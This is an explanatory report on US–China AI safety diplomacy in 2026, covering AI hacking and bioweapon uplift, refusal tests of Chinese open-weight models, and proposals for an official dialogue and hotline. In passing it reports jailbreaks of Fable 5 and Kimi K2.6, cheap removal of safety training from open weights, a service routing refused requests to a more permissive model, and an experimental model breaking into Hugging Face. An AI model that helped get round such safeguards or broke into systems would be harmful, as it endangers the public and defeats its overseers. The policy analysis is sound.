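Events have largely supported the second step. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and estimates of China's lag fell in a similar range. OpenAI was faster. Its GPT-5.5 finished the institute's company network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos. Sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. But Epoch found that the version of Mythos given to Glasswing partners was considerably stronger than the one GPT-5.5 matched, so the lack of a catastrophe is only limited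 reassurance.

The last step causes the most difficulty, because governments are potential attackers as well as potential victims. In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which relays that report, about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model to its needs. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

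If the report is accurate, Mythos strengthened the case for racing as well as for talks, because the US government had little reason to accept limits on what states may do with such models and China had good reason to want its own. Zhou openly drew that conclusion, describing the use of AI to find flaws as valuable for protecting infrastructure and for offensive operations.

This objection does not rule out a narrower version of the argument. Two governments can both want a weapon and still prefer that nobody else has it, as Washington and Moscow did when they backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On that view, the United States and China could usefully discuss how developers protect their models from theft and misuse by criminals, while leaving their own intelligence agencies out of the talks. Bessent described the summit's result in similar terms, as a protocol on "best practices"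 to keep non-state actors from obtaining the models.

Even this would probably require more of China. Most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and after that no government can control who uses them. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best open models less than a year behind the frontier.

State hacking also gives the two governments a reason to talk even if neither accepts limits. If an AI system attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing who had read about the NSA and Mythos might well suspect the United States, even if a criminal gang was responsible. White House officials told Reuters before the summit that models like Mythos made a channel of communication essential to avoid conflicts over their use. The proposals for an AI hotline are a response to this danger.

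Geopolitechs compared Mythos to earlier shocks that had pushed governments into agreements, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Chernobyl disaster. The comparison is a little generous, because Chernobyl was an actual catastrophe, whereas the alarm over Mythos rested on a company's account of what its model could do, and most of the evidence was still secret when the two presidents met. Such a warning can get a subject onto an agenda quickly, but the two governments may not keep an agreement once the alarm fades.

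### Fable, the export order and later versions

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. It also released a more capable model, Mythos 5, for restricted use. A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such abilities widely.

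Within days, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got Fable to give them information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that his warning, together with fears of unauthorised Chinese access, led the administration to act. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreigners anywhere in the world. In response, the company switched both models off for everyone.

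By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved US users. MacCarthy and Schonander called the episode a setback for stable AI governance in the United States. They also advised leaving Chinese access to American models off the agenda for talks, since the analyst Paul Triolo had described such access as "politically radioactive" in Washington.

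In October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals. The programme included Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into it. On 9 November, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

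## The fear of AI-designed bioweapons and the tests of Kimi K2.5

Analysts who wanted the two governments to talk often gave biological weapons as their clearest example of a shared danger, because an outbreak crosses borders whoever starts it. In *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Hürriyet Daily News' printing of the AFP report, McGuire warned that a bioweapon made by a non-state actor using AI could be catastrophic for both the United States and China. Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that people could misuse a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause such harm anywhere.

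Governments have their own uses for hacking tools, as the NSA's reported work with Mythos suggests. A contagious disease is less attractive to them because it may spread to their own people. The United States and China have also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and a state that used one would risk retaliation, which a small group with no territory to lose has much less reason to fear. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that safeguards on AI models might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state, which early detection and attribution might deter. Talks about model safeguards therefore suit the threat from small groups better than the threat from governments.

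### The Brookings essays on non-state actors

Two American and two Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue examined that threat in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* in January 2026. In the opening essay, Kyle Chan singles out biological weapons, arguing that AI could help groups without expertise obtain materials, follow laboratory procedures and make pathogens more dangerous. He also warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users turn to whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. To prevent it, he proposes common safety guidelines for models, an emergency channel and exchanges of information about people who try to misuse the models.

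Qi Haotian largely agrees, but thinks AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak oversight of laboratories, materials that cross borders easily and practical know-how that circulates online. Zheng Lefeng sees an advantage in the subject because the two governments would be restricting third parties, not each other's AI development. But Zheng doubts that two countries are enough. Nuclear non-proliferation relied on controlling critical materials and making governments responsible for the companies and people under their jurisdiction, whereas AI is cheap, commercial and already widespread.

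Michael O'Hanlon is the least hopeful of the four. Biological laboratories and computers don't need the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to monitor, and governments have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks Chan's measures make sense but will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose.

### What AI can contribute to a weapon

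A model can explain known biology, help someone with laboratory work, or design something new. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 differs for each.

AI is already very good at explaining. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets for which there were expert results. The models often did better alone, so the novices were not getting all the help available. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that AI equals or exceeds experts on several tests of knowledge relevant to biosecurity.

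The measured benefit of AI is much smaller for laboratory work, which requires practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, with or without AI, between June and August 2025. There was no significant difference between the groups in overall success or on any single task. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled data estimated a 1.4-fold improvement. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling. The models tested were over a year old by late 2026.

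Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, began from the same concern. They argue that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often holds untrained people back, and they ran a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work. Skill alone would not be enough for an attack either. Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards an attack, because the attacker must still obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. It is hard to test how much AI helps across all these steps.

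Biological design usually involves specialised models trained on genetic or protein data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. In 2025, researchers reported using such models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The makers of one leading model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later got round this precaution by training the model further.

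These tools normally need an expert user. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose AI agents can take the first steps in operating them, which could reduce the need for expertise. But in August Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The AI-designed weapon that AFP described was therefore a reasonable fear about the near future, but the help that AI demonstrably gave in 2026 was mostly with knowledge.

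In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or treatments.

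### Kimi K2.5 and later tests of Chinese models

If attackers can choose among models, the least guarded capable model matters most. MacCarthy and Schonander argued in May that China's open-source models were riskier than American ones. Their example was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They said a recent risk evaluation showed that it refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than US models did. Their article covers this finding in one sentence and does not name the evaluator or report any refusal rates. This is weak support for a claim about China's open-source models in general, but later tests provide more.

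The most detailed evaluation is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and it roughly matched a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and other Chinese and American models a private set of sensitive biology questions, first directly and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied and how much relevant detail it contained. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

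The graders did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how willing the models were to help, not how useful their help was. The comparison was also uneven, because the American models ran as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added, while CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests. But someone planning an attack could also download GLM-5.2 and avoid that service, so CAISI's setup was realistic for this purpose.

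SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, including 398 that a model should refuse from a member of the public. The strictest closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, refused nearly all of them. The strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio also asked 144 harmless questions, and almost every model answered almost all of them, so strict safeguards need not block much ordinary biology.

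Over three months, SecureBio saw refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise by almost 30 per cent, while refusals by two other American models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, fell. A comparison between Chinese and US models therefore depends on which models the tester picks and when.

CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* is even harder to reconcile with MacCarthy and Schonander's general claim. It reports on a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with many kinds of terrorism. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The models fulfilled 17 per cent of requests when testers stated a harmful purpose, and 42 per cent when they gave the purpose as research instead.

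Differences in wording may also explain why GLM-5.2 did worse in another test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. A model may well treat such a task as ordinary science.

Later Kimi models have had less public testing in biology. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and obtained dangerous material, some of it about bioweapons. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from a joint examination by British and American government testers in July, covered only hacking.

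### Why open weights matter

A company that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse, filter answers and ban users. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British institute that tested Mythos, explains that these measures require control over access, which developers give up when they publish a model's weights. Developers can still train the model to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. Guerra's team tried this on several open-weight models and found it trivial and cheap. Tech Against Terrorism's tests included two models whose safety training had been removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests.

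One practical obstacle is that removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities. Another is that the largest models need hardware that few individuals own. CTC Sentinel points out that users wouldn't need that hardware if somebody ran a model stripped of its refusals as an online service.

Open-weight models also "cannot be recalled once released", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in a passage quoted by China Daily. In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone after the US export order because the model ran under its control. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have done that with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Testing before release is therefore especially important for open models, but most developers do little of the testing that specialists recommend. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues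 (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all the standards they proposed, and most met none.

One of Anthropic's cases resembles the safety arbitrage that Chan described. A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another developer. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days. Some users had links to military institutions, so a weak safeguard anywhere can help state programmes as well as terrorists.

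More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a July letter. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need capable models they can inspect and adapt. Hall gives an example in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The argument about defenders is weaker for biology, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software.

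Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers probably would not stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. If he is right, American safeguards against bioweapons depend partly on what Chinese developers publish. Yet in July MacCarthy and Schonander advised keeping open-source policy out of the talks. That would make the talks easier to hold, but they would not cover the decision to release a model openly, which most affects whether its safeguards survive.

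### Whether Beijing shares the fear

Sheehan and Gewirtz disagreed about this on ChinaTalk just before the summit. Sheehan said that Americans who want to make AI risks vivid quickly turn to terrorists with bioweapons, and that people in China had long been more sceptical. His explanation, which he called "half-baked", was that Americans see themselves as a target for terrorists from all over the world, while Chinese officials think of terrorism mainly as a domestic problem involving one ethnic group. He added that when those officials fear an outside enemy, it is usually the United States.

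Gewirtz called this a bad take. He said the Communist Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he could think of, and is increasingly fixated on hostile forces. He accepted that Beijing had shown relatively little concern about AI and biological weapons, but attributed this to Chinese assumptions about what AI adds to existing capabilities, which he thought might be changing. The programme's host, Jordan Schneider, added that China tightly restricts public discussion of terrorism, so a lack of open debate is weak evidence of what officials think.

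The two explanations have different consequences for talks. If Gewirtz is right, good evidence that models can help make weapons should change Chinese policy. If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials could accept the same evidence and still worry mainly about what the US government would do with the models.

Some Chinese experts share the American concern. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, names biological misuse and cyberattacks as the two areas deserving particular attention. She warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and says neither country would benefit. But Xiao's centre at Tsinghua co-hosts the dialogue that produced the Brookings essays, and the dialogue's participants are probably more receptive to this argument than Chinese officials in general. Cai Cuihong's list of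 high-risk subjects for talks, as AI Safety in China summarises it, includes cyberattacks, fraud and nuclear command but not biology.

China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, Graham Webster of Stanford has noted, according to The Next Web. Sheehan said Chinese laboratories' testing for extreme risks was far below the American level, partly because they were busy complying with those rules. In July, Xi encouraged open source but also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

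Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship. The Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. This fits Gewirtz's view that Chinese concern grows with what models can do. It also fits Sheehan's, since one analyst thought Beijing was protecting strategic assets. The reported measures did not address biology, although Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' biological abilities would "soon" be enough to do harm.

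## The proposal for a government dialogue without negotiation

If attackers can choose between American and Chinese models, each government has a reason to care how the other country's developers test and guard theirs. In a Tech Policy Press article of 8 May, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a consultant and former US diplomat, asked the Trump administration to use the Beijing summit to call for a government dialogue on reducing AI risk. Technical experts from both governments would begin by working towards a common understanding of AI's benefits, its possible harms and possible ways to prevent them. They would not negotiate specific outcomes. MacCarthy and Schonander did not ask for limits on models or for inspections, and they did not mention chip export controls.

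### The argument of May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander based their case on both governments' interest in preventing AI from helping criminals or terrorists obtain biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to them, experts in both countries already agree in general terms about these harms and about the countermeasures, including alignment, which means getting AI agents to do what people want, and control, which means keeping agents inside safe environments and strengthening the systems they might attack. They thought the United States would gain from turning this agreement into more precise shared practices, especially since they considered China's open-source models riskier than American ones, citing the test of Kimi K2.5.

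Most of their evidence that China would take part concerned China's domestic policy. They cited Matt Sheehan's observation that an important Chinese technical committee had published a realistic assessment of Chinese models' weaknesses. China had regulated generative AI since 2023 and had recently updated its rules to cover human-like chatbots and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The Trump administration was considering reviews of new models, so officials on both sides would have something to compare.

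There was better evidence of China's willingness to talk than its domestic regulation, since a government can regulate AI strictly at home and still not want to discuss it with a rival. Zheng Lefeng noted in the January essays from Brookings that Trump and Xi had called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, according to AI Safety in China. Beijing also agreed to a dialogue at the summit.

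It is less clear that China was ready for a detailed technical exchange. A later commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy observed that Beijing had consistently asked for technical engagement free of politics but had not publicly set out a clear agenda or objectives. By then, China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using it. The commentary warned that a cycle of such measures from both sides could undermine the dialogue before it began.

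### What the other writers wanted

MacCarthy and Schonander presented their proposal as part of "a growing chorus". The writers they cited wanted the United States and China to cooperate, but several wanted something quite different from an exchange of information.

They cited two columns by Thomas Friedman of the New York Times, whose ambitions were the largest. In the earlier column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman predicted that AI would force the two countries to compete fiercely and also to cooperate more deeply than ever before. After Mythos, he drew on the ideas of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* reports Mundie's view that the two countries must take the lead in controlling who receives the newest AI agents and in building defences for everyone else. Mundie thought this feasible because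 the United States and China had cooperated under Nixon and Mao. He also wanted China and other responsible countries to help build protected spaces within the world's networks, where trusted companies and governments could move their critical services. Tullman (2026) reproduces that passage from Friedman's April column, *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*. Shared control of distribution and jointly built networks would both require long negotiations.

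In Project Syndicate in April, S. Alex Yang and the law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the whole world about as badly as the COVID pandemic did. Zhang's (2026) summary in *The global AI threat has arrived* adds that attackers have a growing advantage because people and organisations are slow to repair their defences. On this argument, the United States has an economic stake in the security of Chinese factories even if it distrusts the Chinese government. But the most direct way to protect those factories would be to let Chinese defenders use models like Mythos, an option MacCarthy and Schonander later said should not even be on the agenda.

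David Meale, a former deputy head of the US embassy in Beijing, wanted AI governance to be "a defining issue for the summit", but in the remark quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander he did not specify what the leaders should agree on. Sebastian Mallaby wanted an agreement on AI safety, which The Wire China compares to the US–Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons.

MacCarthy and Schonander quoted Kyle Chan's proposal for official channels, nonbinding guidelines and limited information sharing, which was the closest to their own. Chan goes on to say in the original, Brookings' *What will happen when Trump meets Xi?* (2026), that both countries will be wary of anything that could "tie their own hands". MacCarthy and Schonander left this out, although it supports their preference for talks without commitments.

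*Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a longer interview by Hass and Chan, describes the guidelines in more detail. They would define high-risk uses and set basic restrictions on what models may do, including how far they may help with hacking, chemistry and biology. The two sides would share examples of prompts and answers from attempted misuse, the patterns of behaviour behind them and the kinds of people involved. In January Chan had also suggested sharing the possible identities of those people, but by the spring he mentioned only "categories of threat actors", perhaps because naming suspects to a rival government would be much harder to arrange.

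Two governments cannot write even nonbinding guidelines together without negotiating over the wording, so MacCarthy and Schonander accepted a little negotiation when they endorsed Chan's list in May. By July they were stricter, writing that the two sides should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms".

### Seven years of unofficial talks

MacCarthy and Schonander cited the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which began in October 2019, as evidence that official talks could be productive. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, and teams of specialists in technology and national security met regularly in neutral countries. The meetings continued through the pandemic and under two US presidents. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application,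 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

Much of the dialogue's published work defines terms. In August 2024 it produced a glossary of AI terms, which Colin Kahl, an American participant, described to China Daily as a shared framework for discussion. Brookings calls the results "parallel glossaries", which suggests that each side kept its own definitions. That may have been more useful than a single list, since Dong Ting, a participant from Tsinghua, said that comparing definitions helped the group find where the two sides' ideas of risk diverged. Kimmel explains that such differences matter for official talks because when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may be thinking of protecting China's security and its own technology from foreign threats, while an American official may hear a promise to protect users. An agreement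 that depends on such a phrase would mean little.

The participants also agreed that human control over nuclear decisions is important, which Biden and Xi later affirmed in Lima. The dialogue may have helped prepare that statement, but the similarity alone doesn't prove it.

Two American participants discussed the value of such meetings in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference in July. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the two governments were interested in the dialogue because they had common goals, but that they did not trust each other. He added that unofficial experts have time for long discussions and studies, which officials rarely do. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said progress had been uneven, with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. He thought people should judge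 the official talks with that in mind.

But Hass also called the official Geneva meeting of 2024 "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation. The unofficial dialogue had been running for more than four years by then and had given experts ideas and a vocabulary, but the officials still arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Hass concluded that diplomats had to settle the next meeting's agenda and aims beforehand. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that the unofficial talks helped, but those talks did not replace diplomatic preparation.

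### The Cold War precedent

MacCarthy and Schonander compared their proposal to the work that the United States and the Soviet Union did together on ways to verify arms control, including satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. They argued that if those two rivals could collaborate on verification, the United States and China should be able to discuss the best ways to red-team a model, which means trying to make it assist with something harmful, such as a chemical weapon. They conceded that the comparison was "not completely analogous".

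The difference is large because the US–Soviet work served binding treaties. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences, and each used satellites to check on the other. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit the relevant sites. Each side gave up some secrecy because it wanted proof that the other was keeping its promises. MacCarthy and Schonander want talks without commitments, so their experts would have nothing to verify. An American who explained a good test for dangerous biological knowledge to a Chinese colleague would not learn whether any Chinese model had passed it.

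This also makes their proposal easier to carry out. Arms inspectors needed access to secret military sites, whereas experts can discuss the general design of a test without handing over a model. The precedent shows that bitter rivals can do careful technical work together, but not that they will when neither has made a commitment the other wants to check.

Edelman drew a looser lesson from the same history, that Washington and Moscow could sometimes discuss serious security interests while remaining enemies. That seems right, and it is enough to justify a meeting. Kimmel thinks China's present nuclear policy is a stronger parallel to the AI race than the old treaties. China appears to be trying to catch up with the American arsenal and unwilling to negotiate limits while it is behind, and it may see proposals for AI limits as a way to contain its rise. If so, talks that don't involve negotiating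 limits have a better chance of starting.

### The design of July 2026

After Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue, MacCarthy and Schonander described in a 14 July Brookings article how it should work. Specialists from important government agencies would meet regularly and share information, plans and research. They might also promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happened.

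The agenda would be a short list of risks that both sides could treat as technical problems:

- AI systems that make cyberattacks possible;
- AI systems that make it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- unreliable AI systems, for example ones that write defective code or give mistaken advice, where the errors could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

For each risk, the experts would compare how they test models before release and what they do to reduce the danger. Kimmel's small survey of former officials and unofficial participants gives some support to the item on weapons. When he combined the ratings for feasibility and value, threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked near the top, along with biosecurity controls on models and risks from non-state actors.

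The list does not include autonomous weapons, although US media had reported them as one of three AI topics for the summit, according to The Wire China. Leaving them out keeps the two militaries out of the talks. But Chan thought Xi might want an official dialogue on military AI, even though neither side was likely to accept binding limits, so the Chinese delegation might have tried to put the subject back on the agenda.

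MacCarthy and Schonander worried that the delegations could be mismatched again, as they were in Geneva. They mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the few leaders on the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee. His presence would give the meeting authority but could make it more political. That was one reason they wanted the United States to pair senior officials with technical experts.

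The two governments, however, were now coordinating AI issues mainly through their trade negotiators, according to a Reuters report cited in a commentary from Fudan University. The commentary said this was practical because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, but it expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander described meetings between government experts, but Kimmel pointed out that much of the expertise was in companies, universities and safety organisations, and that both governments were still recruiting specialists. He suggested asking outsiders for public comments before the talks, as Washington had done for its new Board of Trade with China.

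### The subjects kept off the table

MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to exclude three disputes from the dialogue, including the one over export controls. They said China should not obtain better chips in return for promises about safety, and the United States should not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the purpose of the chip controls. They noted that people who want tighter controls could still support the dialogue, as McGuire does.

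They thought the two countries should work together on the unsolved problem of keeping safeguards in place after users download and alter an open-source model. They distinguished this cooperation from pressure on China to restrict open models. Chinese developers publish their models so that companies at home and abroad will build on them, and Beijing would therefore see any demand to restrict them as an attempt to weaken its industry. The demand would also be inconsistent with American policy, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models and praised their "geostrategic value".

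The third exclusion was Chinese access to American models, although MacCarthy and Schonander accepted that Chinese institutions might find the latest ones useful for defence. This is the weakest of the three on its merits, because they cited Yang and Zhang's warning about Chinese manufacturing. It may still have been necessary, because allowing access was so unpopular in Washington.

The proposal was equally cautious about other countries. Under it, the dialogue might one day grow into a network of specialised regulators, like the international network of AI safety institutes that started in 2024 without China, but it would still make no rules. China's plan for a world AI cooperation organisation and an American-led coalition raised at the G7 would go ahead separately, if at all.

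### Parallel action

The design is based on Sheehan's suggestion that the two countries hold "parallel" discussions and take parallel actions. Each side would explain which risks it sees, how it measures them and what it does about them. It would then adopt whatever measures it finds worthwhile, regardless of what the other side does. MacCarthy and Schonander took the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model because they thought each country would have kept humans in control anyway. In January, Qi Haotian had similarly proposed that both countries adopt basic safeguards in parallel, such as limits on models' answers about chemistry and biology.

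The main advantage of such talks is that neither side can cheat, because neither has promised anything. The talks therefore need no inspectors and very little trust, but they can still change behaviour. For example, if Chinese testers learn that a cheap filter blocks most dangerous questions about biology, they may recommend it to Chinese developers simply because it protects China.

Parallel action is harder to achieve when the measures are expensive. Suppose that proper testing would delay a new model by several months. Each government might be willing to require the delay if the other did too, but not if it meant losing the market to a rival. Parallel action rules out that bargain. Safety arbitrage, the problem for which Chan proposed common guidelines, creates the same difficulty. MacCarthy and Schonander's complaint about Chinese models implies that the United States needs China to do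 something differently, but under their proposal it could only try to persuade China to do so.

### Limits later, or not at all

McGuire wanted the dialogue to lead eventually to agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for red lines as part of a crisis mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that both were asking for more than the next phase could deliver. They wrote that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might eventually become part of the dialogue, but only after a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust. The political scientist Zhiqun Zhu told China Daily (2026) that agreeing on where and how countries may use AI would be "a tall order".

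MacCarthy (2026) made a more ambitious proposal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published on the same day as the Brookings article. Independent auditors would test all models before release for dangers in hacking, bioweapons and loss of human control, using standards set by a neutral body. The United States could require cloud companies and model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face to host only those foreign open models that had passed. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one. Without such guarantees, MacCarthy expected each country to ban the other's models, at a high cost to American companies that use Chinese ones. Airbnb, for example, reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

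MacCarthy saw the dialogue as the first step towards this system, though he expected no agreement at that stage. The two articles are consistent if the certificates come much later and through a separate process. But a Chinese official who read both might well suspect that the seemingly harmless exchange of methods was preparation for American control over which Chinese models reach the American market. The Brookings design is meant to avoid this kind of suspicion.

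The opposite worry is that the talks would never produce results. Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible, adding a success to an otherwise difficult summit or delaying binding rules. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) saw signs of this right after the Beijing meeting. When reporters asked Trump whether the guardrails he had discussed with Xi concerned biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he answered, "Could be, yeah." The institute concluded that the two sides had not yet defined a common problem and that both had strong incentives to stay vague. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list of risks would make the talks more specific only if the governments wanted them to be.

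Stronger commitments do not always help. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' advantage. Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A promise about AI that nobody could check might fail in the same way and leave both sides more suspicious. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, Kimmel would begin with easy information sharing, but he wants a working group that then moves on to real technical and political cooperation.

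Expectations were still low when Xi visited Washington in September. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement. After the visit, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that binding rules were not an option, since neither government wanted to slow its AI development and China suspected that American talk of safety was meant to keep it in second place. At best, he hoped the new dialogue would help each country better understand the other's position on AI safety. Bresnick considered that a modest result, but it is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had asked for in May.

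## How earlier hotlines with Moscow and Beijing worked

Regular meetings of experts are little use in an emergency, so several analysts also wanted a crisis hotline for AI incidents. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and their leaders have used it during several wars. Washington and Beijing have had one since 1998 and have added others, but in most of the crises since then Chinese officials have refused American calls or left them unanswered.

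### The line to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while their leaders exchanged letters through embassies. On 26 October, a messenger delivered a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about half a day later (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger to the Western Union office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. On 28 October, Khrushchev broadcast a message by radio, and President John F. Kennedy replied before he had received the official text (*Department of State Telegram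 Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

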